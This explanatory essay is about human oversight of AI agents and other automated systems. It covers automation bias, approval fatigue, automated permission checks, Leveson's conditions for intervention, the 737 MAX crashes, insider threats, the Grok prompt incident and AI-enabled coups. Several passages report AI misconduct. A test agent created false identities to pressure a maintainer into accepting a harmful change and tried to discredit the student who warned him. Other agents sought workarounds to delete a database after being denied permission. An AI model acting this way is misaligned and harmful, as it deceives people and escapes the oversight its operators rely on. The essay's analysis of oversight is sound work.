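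The group that judged first gave its initial answers without the AI, so those answers also show how physicians did alone. They did not get significantly worse. In the first block, the AI was good, and physicians' review lowered its accuracy, so physicians with the AI did worse than the AI alone. From the second block onwards, the AI was bad and lowered the physicians' accuracy. Physicians with the AI then did better than the AI alone but worse than physicians alone.

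Afterwards, only six of the 48 physicians mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when the researchers asked directly whether it had changed. In the group that judged first, confidence in their own classifications fell sooner than trust in the AI, so Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the physicians doubted themselves instead of the AI.

Deferring to the AI was reasonable given what the researchers had told the physicians. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time and believes that the AI is right 96% of the time. If their errors are independent and they disagree, the odds are six to one that the AI is right, so she has no reason to prefer her own judgment even if she formed it before seeing the AI's.

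A physician could detect a malfunction by counting how often she disagrees with the AI. If the system is 96% accurate, she should disagree with it in about two cases out of ten, but in the last block of the experiment she would have disagreed in eight. A hospital's computer could count disagreements across all its physicians, but only if they record their own judgement before they see the AI's. This may be a better reason for judging first than the one the experiment tested. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy physician to detect a malfunction.

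The experiment has clear limits. The physicians heard isolated recordings in a quiet room and knew little about the patients. A physician who could examine the patient might trust her own judgement more. The AI's performance declined steeply, and a gradual decline would probably be harder to notice. The blocks always came in the same order, so practice or tiredness could have affected the results in the later ones.

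### Changing what reaches the reviewer

Other remedies change what reviewers see, or how much of it. One shows them evidence instead of a verdict. Adding evidence beside a verdict may achieve little, since the physicians could replay the evidence and many still followed the verdict. On the payment team, the screen could first show the result of a test order, such as two charges for one order. The agent's summary, which calls the change a fix for failed payments, could stay hidden until the engineer had looked at that result. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do.

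Companies disagree about how much of an agent's reasoning to show its reviewer. When Anthropic built its automated check, it left out the agent's messages so that the agent's arguments couldn't lead it to a bad decision. A version that included those messages and the output of the agent's tools was worse at spotting actions that went beyond what the user wanted. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), advises giving human reviewers the agent's reasoning, its sources and the possible consequences. AWS offers no evidence for this, and Anthropic's result concerns an automated check, so a team would need to try both approaches with its own reviewers. Whatever the team shows them should come from a source that would be right when the agent is wrong, unlike the Therac-25's dose display, which showed six units during a massive overdose.

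A second remedy is to ask for fewer but more consequential approvals. Claude Code's users rejected only 3% of requests to run a command but 39% of the plans it proposed. This suggests that people still pay attention when a decision seems worth it. It doesn't prove that they catch dangerous plans, because a plan gives people more to dislike and a user may reject one only because they wanted something else. Constant requests also drive people to switch them off, which removes the check on dangerous commands as well as tedious ones. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permissions bypassed.

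AWS recommends sorting an agent's actions by risk. The agent may read data freely, low-risk edits need one reviewer, and payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval. AWS advises using fixed rules for the sorting, because misleading text in a request could lead a language model to classify the request as harmless. To catch the harmful line in the log message, the payment team's rule should be based on what the changed code can do, not on which file it is in.

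The strongest evidence supports putting automated checks first. In Anthropic's experiment, its automated check blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands, while human testers caught 13.6%. The check stopped 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers stopped only six that the check allowed, so using both would have raised the catch rate to 89.6%. The testers caught about 5% of the commands the check missed, well below their overall rate, so those commands were probably harder for people to catch too.

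Plainly dangerous commands are easy to catch, however. Anthropic also tested an earlier version of the check on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than an employee wanted, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. The person who made the request is well placed to judge whether they agreed. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

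As a side effect, automated checks make faults rarer among the changes that engineers review. If a check stops 15 of the payment agent's 20 harmful changes, each engineer will see one a week instead of four, among nearly 200 changes. That one will often be subtle, since the check has removed the obvious ones. The company can compensate by giving her fewer changes and more time for each. If it keeps the saving instead, her approval may become a formality that adds little to the automated check.

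A second reviewer helps only to the extent that she catches what the first one misses. The case here rests more on arithmetic than on experiments. Having two people review everything would take each payment engineer 67 hours a week. Having a second person spend 20 minutes on each of, say, 50 changes to the refund code would take each engineer a little over three hours. The second engineer should not see the first one's decision or the agent's summary until she has reached her own view. If she knows that a colleague has already approved the change, she has a reason to look less closely.

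### Whether to ration human approval or redesign it

In AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, Amazon's security leaders argue that if people must approve every action, approval becomes "reflexive rather than deliberate", and the blame shifts to people whom the company has set up to fail. They propose fixed controls outside the agent to block certain actions, whatever the agent has concluded. People would decide only on consequential matters, such as payments or changes to valuable data. The company would keep records of what the agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened. As these records build up, it could relax approval for one type of operation at a time, and restore it if the results got worse.

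In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, says that people who approve an agent's actions do a good job, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He calls this "the human condition" and compares these reviewers with nurses who respond to every alarm on their first day but miss a real emergency after weeks of false alarms.

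Mitchell and colleagues accept that reviewers get worse, but they blame the tools. They argue that developers measure an agent by its speed and accuracy, and leave users to follow plans and actions that arrive faster than anyone can read them. They want developers to treat the reviewer's needs as equal in importance to the agent's abilities. Their proposed measures include asking questions at risky moments ("what would change your mind?"), grouping related actions into one review, taking breaks, rotating between tasks, planting known errors, and working regularly without AI to prevent loss of skill. They add that if developers train an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, the agent will learn to produce more of it, which could make review worse still.

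Amazon argues that attention is limited and no screen can increase it, so designers should ration it. But Brandwine's alternative, "accountability end to end", still relies on people. Whoever deploys an agent answers for what it does, even if they approved none of the steps. This assumes that responsibility makes people set agents up carefully, and that they can foresee what the agents will do. Brandwine's own example casts doubt on the second assumption. He describes agents that become fixed on deleting a database to upgrade it, and look for another route when they lack permission.

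Mitchell and colleagues assume that most people would review well if they had the time, information, skill and incentives, but they don't assume that willpower is enough. They call fatigue inevitable and favour breaks and rotation partly because these work even when reviewers haven't noticed they are tired.

Anthropic's experiment supports Amazon's description of how review declines with repetition. It can't show that the decline is inevitable, because the testers used an ordinary approval prompt, not one designed to hold their attention. Mitchell and colleagues have not tested their list as a whole, and the physicians gained nothing from judging first, which is one of its items. Amazon therefore has the stronger argument for routine commands. It offers much less advice on how to help people make the few remaining decisions well, which is where the redesign matters. Amazon still relies on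 people for such decisions, since Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that it added reviews by senior engineers after outages linked to AI-assisted changes.

The two positions also overlap more than their slogans suggest. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks and limits on what an agent may do without approval, and AWS advises watching for signs of reviewer fatigue. They differ more over the reviewer's working conditions. Under fixed controls, the payment manager's daily count of approvals would still apply to every change that needs a person's judgement. Mitchell and colleagues would abolish the count, which would probably cost less than any new screen.

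## Giving people the information, authority and means to intervene

A payment engineer with plenty of time and a well-designed screen may still be unable to prevent a loss. She might learn of a double charge on Friday evening when the only person allowed to undo the change is away until Monday. Hollnagel has written that people can detect when something is going wrong and step in before it gets serious. Leveson replies that this is true only if the system's design lets them, and she takes three conditions from Rasmussen:

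- People can tell that the system is in a hazardous state, or heading for one.
- They get accurate information about its current state while they can still prevent the loss.
- They have an action available that gets the system out of trouble.

She applies these to managers and regulators as well as operators, and to any software meant to respond to hazards. Her example of failure is the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, where the 2011 tsunami flooded the basement that held vital electrical equipment. Without power, the operators lost the instruments that monitored the reactors and the means to control them. They were highly trained and tried to respond, but the plant's design left them little they could do.

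### What the payment team would need

| Condition | Questions for the payment team |
|---|---|
| People can tell that something is wrong | Which record of charges would still be right if the agent's code and logs were wrong? Do customers' complaints reach the engineers? |
| They find out in time | How long after release would a double charge show up? How many customers would have paid twice by then? |
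| They have an action that works | Who may undo a change at two in the morning? Has anyone tried it recently? Does it still work once the agent has built 50 more changes on top? |

The agent may have written the log messages as well as the code, so the team needs a record that doesn't depend on either, such as the card network's list of charges. A program could compare that list with the list of orders every few minutes and alert an engineer when one order has two charges.

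A delay before full release gives people time to notice a fault, but whether the fault appears also depends on how many customers have the new code and what the system does during the delay. Suppose a fault would double-charge 30 customers an hour if everyone had the new code, and the team first releases each change to 1% of customers for two hours. On average, 0.6 double charges would occur in that time, and if they occur independently, there is a 55% chance of seeing none. Releasing to 10% of customers for the same two hours would almost certainly reveal the fault, but about six people would be charged twice. Neither release would reveal a fault that appears only when the weekly refunds run, unless they ran during those two hours.

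Undoing a change may not repair the harm it has already done. Going back to yesterday's code stops new double charges but doesn't return anyone's money, so the team needs a second tested procedure for refunds. It can rehearse both procedures on the copy of the service that has no real money in it.

### Boeing's assumptions about pilots

In October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, and in March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa. The two accidents killed 346 people. Both aircraft had a program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. Each aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, and in both accidents that sensor was giving a false reading.

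Boeing relied on the pilots as the safeguard. It assumed they would recognise the unwanted movement as a malfunction they already knew, counter it with switches on the control column and, if necessary, cut the power to the motor that MCAS was driving. Indonesia's accident investigators concluded in their 2019 final report that these assumptions followed industry guidelines but were wrong. The assumptions had made relying on a single sensor seem acceptable.

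Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator, but the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that the tests reproduced the movement without the false sensor reading that would cause it. In the accidents, the false reading also set off the stall warning, which shakes the control column, and warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Unlike the test pilots, who faced one clear problem, the accident crews had to work out which of several warnings mattered.

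None of Leveson's conditions was fully met. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, and an alert that should have warned them that the two sensors disagreed did not work on either aircraft. The pilots also had little time to respond. According to a US House of Representatives committee that investigated the aircraft, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic. The Lion Air captain's action worked only temporarily, because MCAS pushed the nose down again each of the more than 20 times he countered it.

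The Ethiopian crew did cut power to the electric trim, as Boeing had told pilots to do after the first crash. They then had to trim the aircraft by turning a wheel by hand, but at their speed the force of the air made the wheel too hard to turn. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The NTSB later objected that Ethiopia's final report had neglected the crew's part. It argued that they could have recovered by following the existing procedures, which included controlling their speed. The NTSB may be right, and its point matters for training, but a second sensor is a much better safeguard than a procedure that works only if a startled crew also manages the speed amid several false warnings.

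Boeing had, if anything, too much faith in pilots' ability to cope. A designer who sees people as a resource can make this mistake as easily as one who sees them as a hazard, because it takes less work to assume that someone will step in than to check whether they can. The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors, pushes the nose down only once each time the reading rises too high, and leaves pilots enough control to overcome it. Regulators also required simulator training. Pilots are still responsible for dealing with malfunctions, but they now have more information and a less dangerous aircraft.

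### When one person is the last barrier

Keating (2026) observes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that people who want a human to have the final say over dangerous machines often have Stanislav Petrov in mind. Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre in September 1983 when satellites reported an American missile launch, followed by four more. He judged the warning false and did not report it as an attack. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, he distrusted the new satellite system, and ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missiles.

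Petrov had some of what Leveson asks for. He could check one system against another, he had a few minutes, and his job included judging whether an alarm was credible. Meeting the three conditions makes a good intervention possible but doesn't guarantee one, and another officer with the same equipment might have decided differently. Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that his colleagues were all professional soldiers, trained to obey, and that he believed they would have raised the alarm.

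In July 2026, two people with no role in an AI test were its last safeguard. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing agents with their usual safety filters switched off, though it notes that the public does not get the models in this form. One agent proposed a harmful change to a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and offer to improve. The agent created false identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the change, according to an institute statement quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) identifies the person who warned the maintainer as Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student in Texas. The agent tried to discredit Demir from a second account, but the maintainer refused the change.

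On the morning of 28 July, the institute's monitoring flagged data leaving one of its testing systems. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, found the proposed change and stopped all related tests. The institute said it knew of no real-world harm, but it still counted the reliance on human vigilance as a weakness. It had not arranged for a student to be reading that project, and it could not know whether the maintainer would give in to pressure. If nine projects in ten would have caught such a change, agents making ten separate attempts on different projects would have a 65% chance of getting at least one through. A testing body has much more control over what its agents can reach than over who is paying attention to the projects they target.

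The US military's close call began when a person trusted an AI system too much. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported for CNN that an intelligence report during that spring's war with Iran described a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The fullest retelling, Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo into a chatbot, which combined it with public sources and classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and circulated it.

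Armed personnel were preparing to board, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked more closely at the report. They discovered the chatbot's part in it, and the boarding did not go ahead. CNN's account relies on four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). In Europa Press' *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia* (2026), a Pentagon official declined to discuss it, saying only that the department was committed to verifying intelligence rigorously. Keating points out that CNN did not explain how the officials found the error, so outsiders cannot tell whether a routine check caught it or someone happened to be suspicious.

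The standard format had removed a sign that the report needed checking. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She said AI makes it much easier to be confident and much harder to see the source. Officials told CNN that no single set of rules governs how to verify AI-generated information before using it in operations. One simple rule would be to state in the report that a chatbot had identified the cargo, and to attach the ship's manifest. Every reader would then have had a reason to check the identification and could have compared it with the manifest.

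These cases also differ in what would have happened if nobody had acted. The open-source project was safe by default, because a proposed change stays out until the maintainer accepts it. The boarding party would presumably have gone ahead unless someone objected. For the payment team, an unapproved change does no harm, but a harmful change that is already live keeps charging people until somebody undoes it. The team could make live changes safer by default by having the service automatically undo each new one after an hour unless an engineer confirms that charges still match orders. This would sometimes undo a sound change because nobody was available to confirm it. Engineers could also start confirming out of habit, as people do with approvals when they have approval fatigue, so it makes most sense to require confirmation only for code that moves money.

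### Permission to depart from procedure

Sometimes the rules forbid the action that would work. US aviation rules provide for this. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot in command may deviate from any of the general flight rules, but only as far as the emergency requires, and must explain the deviation in writing if the regulator asks. Airline captains may similarly deviate from their company's procedures, but they must keep air traffic control and their airline's dispatchers informed and send a written report within ten days of returning to their home base.

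The payment team could adopt a similar rule. Suppose a live change is double-charging 30 customers an hour, and an engineer has written a repair. During the 40-minute payment test, 20 more customers would pay twice. The rule could let her skip the test if she tells a colleague at once and writes an explanation the next day. The team might limit this exception to restoring code that ran safely the day before, because an untested repair could make things worse. The exception would not cover skipping the test because the queue is long.

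Leveson defends procedures for people who have no time to think. A pilot with twenty seconds before a crash can't reason from first principles and needs a practised response. If that response doesn't work, designers depend on the pilot to try something else. Permission to deviate is therefore most useful when the procedure has already failed, or when people have enough time to see that it doesn't fit the situation.

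Provan, Woods and colleagues (2020), in *Safety II professionals*, want to make this kind of judgement part of everyday safety management. They call Safety-I management *centralised control* and Safety-II management *guided adaptability*. Under guided adaptability, managers study how people handle surprises, advise them on when to give up one goal for another, and provide what they need to coordinate.

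They list the authority to stop work under centralised control. Most organisations can grant that authority easily, because stopping is usually safe and requires no new plan. Deciding how to carry on is harder. If the card network changes its rules overnight, a payment engineer who only has the authority to stop work can block everything. With some guidance, she could hold the changes that affect payments, let the help pages through and ask another team to check the refund code.

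Provan and colleagues find no compelling evidence that safety professionals, whose work mostly supports centralised control, make their organisations safer. This is a reason to look for something better, but not evidence for guided adaptability. They acknowledge that Safety-II has caused practical difficulties for safety professionals, and that nobody had set out what these professionals should do to support it. They also ask when a safety professional should reinforce the plan and when they should support a departure from it. Leveson's approach provides part of the answer, since hazard analysis can identify some departures that no one should make, such as releasing new refund code without testing it.

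David Woods, who co-wrote the paper, has a broader theory about what happens at the limits of a plan. In a 2018 paper he called the ability to stretch at those limits *graceful extensibility*. Every team can handle only a certain range of demands, and eventually something will exceed it. A team that can stretch notices that it is running out of capacity and gets help before it does. A *brittle* team works well up to its limit and then fails suddenly. The San Francisco power cut pushed Waymo's remote staff past their limit by producing more requests than they could answer.

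Reviews leave the payment team's five engineers only about 33 spare hours a week between them. An incident that takes two engineers two full days would use 32 of those. If a manager had already filled the spare hours with other work, the team would skim changes that week, perhaps without anyone having decided that it should. Woods's theory is hard to test because it doesn't specify how much spare capacity is enough, but it does suggest arranging help before it is needed. The company could decide now to have the agent pause when 60 changes are waiting, and choose which other team will lend two engineers.

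Adaptation can also hide the fault that made it necessary. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same trouble with MCAS on the same aircraft. They cut the power to the motor and flew on to Jakarta. Their entry in the maintenance log mentioned the airspeed and altitude warnings, but according to the Indonesian investigators it left out the shaking control column and the decision to cut the power. The mechanics worked on the problems listed in the log, and the next crew took off the following morning without knowing what had gone wrong or what had fixed it. The first crew's adaptation saved everyone on board, but a fuller report might also have saved the people on the next flight, which is why the duty to report is as important as the permission to deviate.

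A departure that causes no trouble can become a habit. Leveson describes outpatient surgery centres where doctors and nurses often waive checklists and the pause before an operation to keep up with the number of patients. She compares this to prescribing an approved drug for an unapproved purpose. A doctor may have good reasons to do so, but one patient's recovery doesn't prove that the new use is safe, and only careful studies can provide high assurance. The payment team could treat its departures in the same way. If engineers skip the payment test once in six months, the permission is probably working. If they skip it five times a month, the team should find out whether the test is too slow or the emergencies aren't emergencies, before skipping it becomes the usual procedure.

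### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those employers use to sort job applicants or banks use to judge who can repay a loan. Article 14 covers *providers*, who develop the systems, and Article 26 covers *deployers*, who use them in their work.

| Leveson's condition | Article 14: providers | Article 26: deployers |
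|---|---|---|
| People can tell that something is wrong | Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies and interpret its output | Monitor the system, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months |
| They find out in time | No explicit requirement on timing | Give overseers the "necessary support" |
| They have an action that works | Overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system safely | Choose overseers with the competence, training and authority they need; suspend use if the system may present a serious risk |

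The two articles fit the first and third conditions fairly well. Article 26 is also right to mention authority, because an override button is of little use if the overseer needs a manager's permission to press it. But neither article limits workload, so a company could give its overseers complete logs and a stop button, yet send them cases faster than they can read them. A court might decide that "necessary support" includes enough time, or that oversight without enough time is not "effective", as Article 14 requires. A stop button may also be the wrong tool. Stopping the payment agent would prevent new changes, but the harmful code it wrote yesterday would continue to charge customers.

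Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias. Awareness alone probably won't achieve much, given how readily experienced radiologists accepted wrong suggestions. The rules are stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police, border and asylum work. This comes closer to an independent check, provided the second person doesn't simply read the first one's conclusion.

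Both articles were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices and lifts. The payment company's coding agent probably falls outside both groups, since writing software for a payment service is not on the list. The Act also excludes AI used only for military purposes, so neither article would apply to a European navy that relied on a chatbot's account of a ship's cargo.

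## Guarding against malicious insiders

A payment engineer who has the authority to undo a harmful change at two in the morning could use the same authority to release one. Safety engineers mostly plan for people who mean well, but security engineers also plan for an *insider threat*, the risk that someone with authorised access harms the organisation or its system on purpose. They don't need to suspect anyone in particular. Few employees ever cause such harm, but the CERT Insider Threat Center, part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), points out that insiders' knowledge and access let them get past security measures by legitimate means. Precautions against insiders also help when an outsider steals an engineer's password, because the system can't distinguish the thief from the engineer.

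Probabilities of accidental error don't fit the risk from malicious insiders, who can choose where to put a fault. The payment engineers stop 11 of the 15 harmful changes that the AI agent accidentally makes to substantial code, but only one of the five in small edits, which they just glance at. Only a quarter of the accidental faults are in small edits, but an engineer who wanted to charge customers twice would put the fault there every time. The relevant catch rate is therefore 20%, not the overall 60%, and she could lower it further by waiting for a Friday with a long queue. Even if the fault had to go in a substantial change, four independent attempts would give her a 71% chance of getting at least one through, and each rejected attempt would look like another of the agent's mistakes.

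All this assumes that a colleague reviews what she asks for. If she can approve it herself, the catch rate is zero.

### The standard measures and their costs

| Measure | In the payment team | Cost in flexibility |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege: people get only the access their job needs | Engineers can approve code but can't open customers' accounts | Someone who spots a fault outside her area must find a colleague with access |
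| Separation of duties: no one controls every step of a task | Whoever requests a change can't approve it | The person who understands the change best has to wait for someone who knows it less well |
| Two-person approval | Refund code needs two engineers | The second reviews take 17 hours a week, and urgent repairs wait for a second person |
| Records that no one can alter | Requests, approvals and reversals go to a store that neither the engineers nor their manager can edit | Honest mistakes stay on file too, which may discourage people from improvising |

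An AI agent can undermine both rules against approving your own work and limits on access without anyone noticing. Software teams commonly forbid people to approve code they wrote. If the agent writes all the code, an engineer can request a change and approve it herself, and the log will still show an author and a different approver. The rule therefore has to cover code that people asked an agent to write. An engineer who can't open customers' accounts may also be able to have an agent open them for her, so the agent should have no more access than the person it is working for.

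Records make it harder for insiders to do harm secretly, though they don't stop anybody. In one common design, each entry includes a code calculated from the entry before it, so an edited entry no longer matches the code in the next one. That works only if someone else keeps a copy, since a person who controls the whole record can recalculate every code.

These limits burden honest staff every day, even if none of their colleagues is ever malicious. If the limits are too tight, people share passwords, and then actions are recorded under the wrong person's name. Many organisations compromise with an emergency account. An engineer who opens it gets wide access for, say, an hour, and all her colleagues get an alert. This would help with a double charge on a Friday night. It would also give a malicious engineer an hour of wide access, though she couldn't use it unnoticed.

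Workarounds also give malice somewhere to hide. If engineers skip the payment test five times a month, nobody will look twice at the sixth.

### The unauthorised change to Grok

Grok is a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Like other chatbots, it follows a *system prompt*, written instructions that it receives along with the user's message. On 14 May 2025, it began answering questions about baseball and video games with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that largely lacks evidence.

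VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces the company's explanation. At about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, directing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. xAI had a code review process for prompt changes, and whoever made this one circumvented it. The company announced that it would do the following:

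- publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could comment on every change;
- add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review;
- set up a team to respond at any hour to bad answers that automated systems had missed.

The second promise suggests that the review had been required but that nothing in the system enforced it. xAI didn't confirm this, name the person, give a motive or explain how the change got through. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that the company didn't say what had happened to the staff involved. Grok's replies to users attributed the change to "some rogue employee", but a chatbot's output is not evidence of who edited its instructions.

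The person may also have been careless. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, told the Associated Press that someone seemed to have hard-coded the answer and made a mistake that caused it to appear far more often than intended, according to Arab News' *Elon Musk’s AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa’s racial* (2025). If she is right, the mistake exposed the change, which might have lasted for weeks if it had affected only questions about South Africa.

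The May incident was the second of its kind in three months. In February, users had noticed that Grok was playing down criticism of Musk and Donald Trump. Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* quotes Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, describing an employee who changed the prompt without asking anyone because they thought it "would help". By that account, the employee worked around the rule without malice. A technical block on unreviewed changes would have stopped the February change, and probably the May one too, whatever the motive. That is a good reason to build the block before finding out why people get round the rule.

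The block would not have helped in July, when Grok posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler. Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X* (2025) reports that xAI had just updated its published instructions to tell Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI blamed an update to other code that fed into the system. Nobody has suggested that an intruder or a rogue employee made either change. Willison also found that a line xAI blamed for the posts was missing from its published prompts. Staff were copying prompts to GitHub by hand, so the public record could differ from the prompts Grok was following. By November, according to the Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025), xAI was publishing prompts regularly, which was more than Google DeepMind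 or Meta did for their leading models.

### Why screening mostly flags innocent people

When few staff are malicious, even a fairly accurate detector flags mostly innocent people, which makes it hard to single out the malicious ones and leave everyone else alone. Suppose a company has 10,000 staff, five of them malicious, and a detector that catches 90% of malicious people and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It would flag four or five of the malicious people and about 200 of the other 9,995. Only about 2% of the roughly 204 people flagged would be malicious.

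The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) explains that the numbers of false alarms and misses depend on the test's accuracy, the threshold for a positive result and how common the target behavior is. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more malicious people. Suppose a detector screened about 10,000 employees, five of them malicious, and wrongly flagged only one honest person in 1,000 but caught just 40% of the malicious ones. It would flag about 12 people, two of them malicious. It would miss the other three, and their clean results might reassure their managers.

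The same detector would be far more useful after a known event. Suppose the records prove that one of the five payment engineers sabotaged the refund code, but nothing indicates which one. Each now has a 20% chance of being the culprit, and a positive result raises that to 92%. Partly for this reason, the National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002) advises the US government not to rely on lie detectors to screen staff for spies. Lie detectors are far from perfect, but they do well above chance in investigations of specific events.

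A company can still use a weak detector of malicious insiders to decide which records to read again, but it should not use one to decide whom to dismiss. Two-person approval has the advantage that nobody has to know who is malicious.

### Supporting staff so that fewer turn against the organisation

Harsh controls can increase the threat from insiders by alienating staff. In *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats*, Moore, Perl and colleagues (2016) examined whether supporting staff could reduce that threat. They began with three cases in which disgruntled insiders had deliberately done harm. They used public sources to rate each insider's engagement with the job, connection to co-workers and *perceived organisational support*. The last of these is how far people believe their employer values them, cares about their wellbeing and treats them fairly. Perceived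 support was negative in all three cases, engagement in two and connection to co-workers in only one. Colleagues who get on well with someone therefore can't be very confident that the person poses no threat.

The SEI team then surveyed insider-threat professionals, one per organisation. It asked them to estimate how often cyber theft and sabotage happened where they worked, and how supported and fairly treated the staff felt, because asking employees to confess to sabotage would not have worked. In the 23 usable responses, one extra point of perceived support on the survey's five-point scales went with about one point less misbehaviour (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.7). The link with fair treatment was weaker but also statistically significant.

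This evidence is weak, as Moore and colleagues largely acknowledge. They recruited through personal contacts, so the result may not hold for other organisations, and only 22% of the respondents answered every question. Each respondent also estimated both support and misbehaviour, and someone who thinks well of their employer could easily rate support too high and misbehaviour too low. Misbehaviour might also reduce support, if an organisation that has just suffered a theft starts treating everyone as a suspect.

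The team's simulation can't show whether reducing discontent prevents attacks, because it assumes that every attacker is disgruntled first. It models about 1,000 staff, of whom 18% are disgruntled, and assumes that one disgruntled person in 500 attacks each year. That produces about six incidents in 20 years, or half as many if people become dissatisfied 50% more slowly and satisfied 50% faster. Under the same assumptions, 499 out of 500 disgruntled staff don't attack in any given year, so managers shouldn't treat unhappy staff as suspects.

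A later article from the same research programme, *Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence*, claims more than its evidence supports. It cites the 2016 work for the claim that neglecting support leads to more incidents, though that work left causation open. Its practical advice is better. It recommends pairing each control with something that makes the control fairer or easier to bear: penalties with a confidential way to complain, monitoring with more say over one's own work, and investigations with a duty to look for evidence that the suspect is innocent. These measures are worth adopting even if they prevent no sabotage, but they will do little about someone who took the job to steal or who is being blackmailed.

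### Distrusting overseers, and depending on them to refuse

In 2023, writing about a draft of the EU's AI Act, the legal scholar Johann Laux argued for building "institutionalised distrust" into human oversight of AI from the start. He takes the idea from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka. People in a democracy can risk trusting officials because elections, courts and divided powers limit the damage a bad one can do. A jury has twelve members partly because one juror might be corrupt.

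Laux gives two reasons to distrust the people who oversee AI. They may lack the skill, and they may have the wrong incentives, such as an auditor who wants the developer's business again next year. He proposes that public bodies justify their oversight with evidence, rotate auditors, take decisions in groups, limit each institution's powers, let people challenge outcomes, and work in the open. He acknowledges that rotation loses experience and that groups can amplify their members' errors. He thinks the EU AI Act's two-person check on biometric matches makes sense as a guard against bad incentives. But improving judgement would require a third person, he argues, because pooling the views of only two people almost never helps.

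Replacing distrusted overseers with an AI that never takes a bribe could reduce corruption, but it would also remove a safeguard against coups. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains that anyone who tries to seize power illegitimately has so far needed many others to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. During the Soviet coup attempt of August 1991, members of the KGB's Alpha unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. A leader whose soldiers and officials were AI systems loyal to him alone would not face that risk of refusal.

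The protection that refusal offers depends on how many people must agree and how easily a leader can replace them. In May 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. His superiors replaced and later imprisoned him, and the army still entered the city. But if an order needs 20 people who can't be replaced in time, and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is 88%. Twenty copies of one AI model would probably all obey or all refuse, so the chance would stay near 10%. People also influence one another, so 88% is too high for any real group, but they would have to conform a great deal for the chance to fall to 10%.

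Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI systems to refuse illegitimate orders. That would help, but whoever controls the training and the instructions could still misuse the systems. At xAI, one edit to Grok's instructions changed what it told people across X. Someone who wanted to change what a thousand human staff said would have had to persuade them, and one of them might have told a journalist.

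The two concerns conflict less than they seem to. Laux usually proposes guarding against an untrustworthy official by giving another person the power to check him. Davidson and colleagues also fear that too few people will hold power. Both arguments are reasons for a company not to respond to insider threats by giving one manager a staff of obedient agents, since that manager is an insider too.

### One person to stop, two to release

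A company might try to satisfy both with different rules for different actions. Anyone could stop the work or report a concern, to someone outside their chain of command if necessary. Releasing a consequential change, widening someone's access or doing anything irreversible would require two people.

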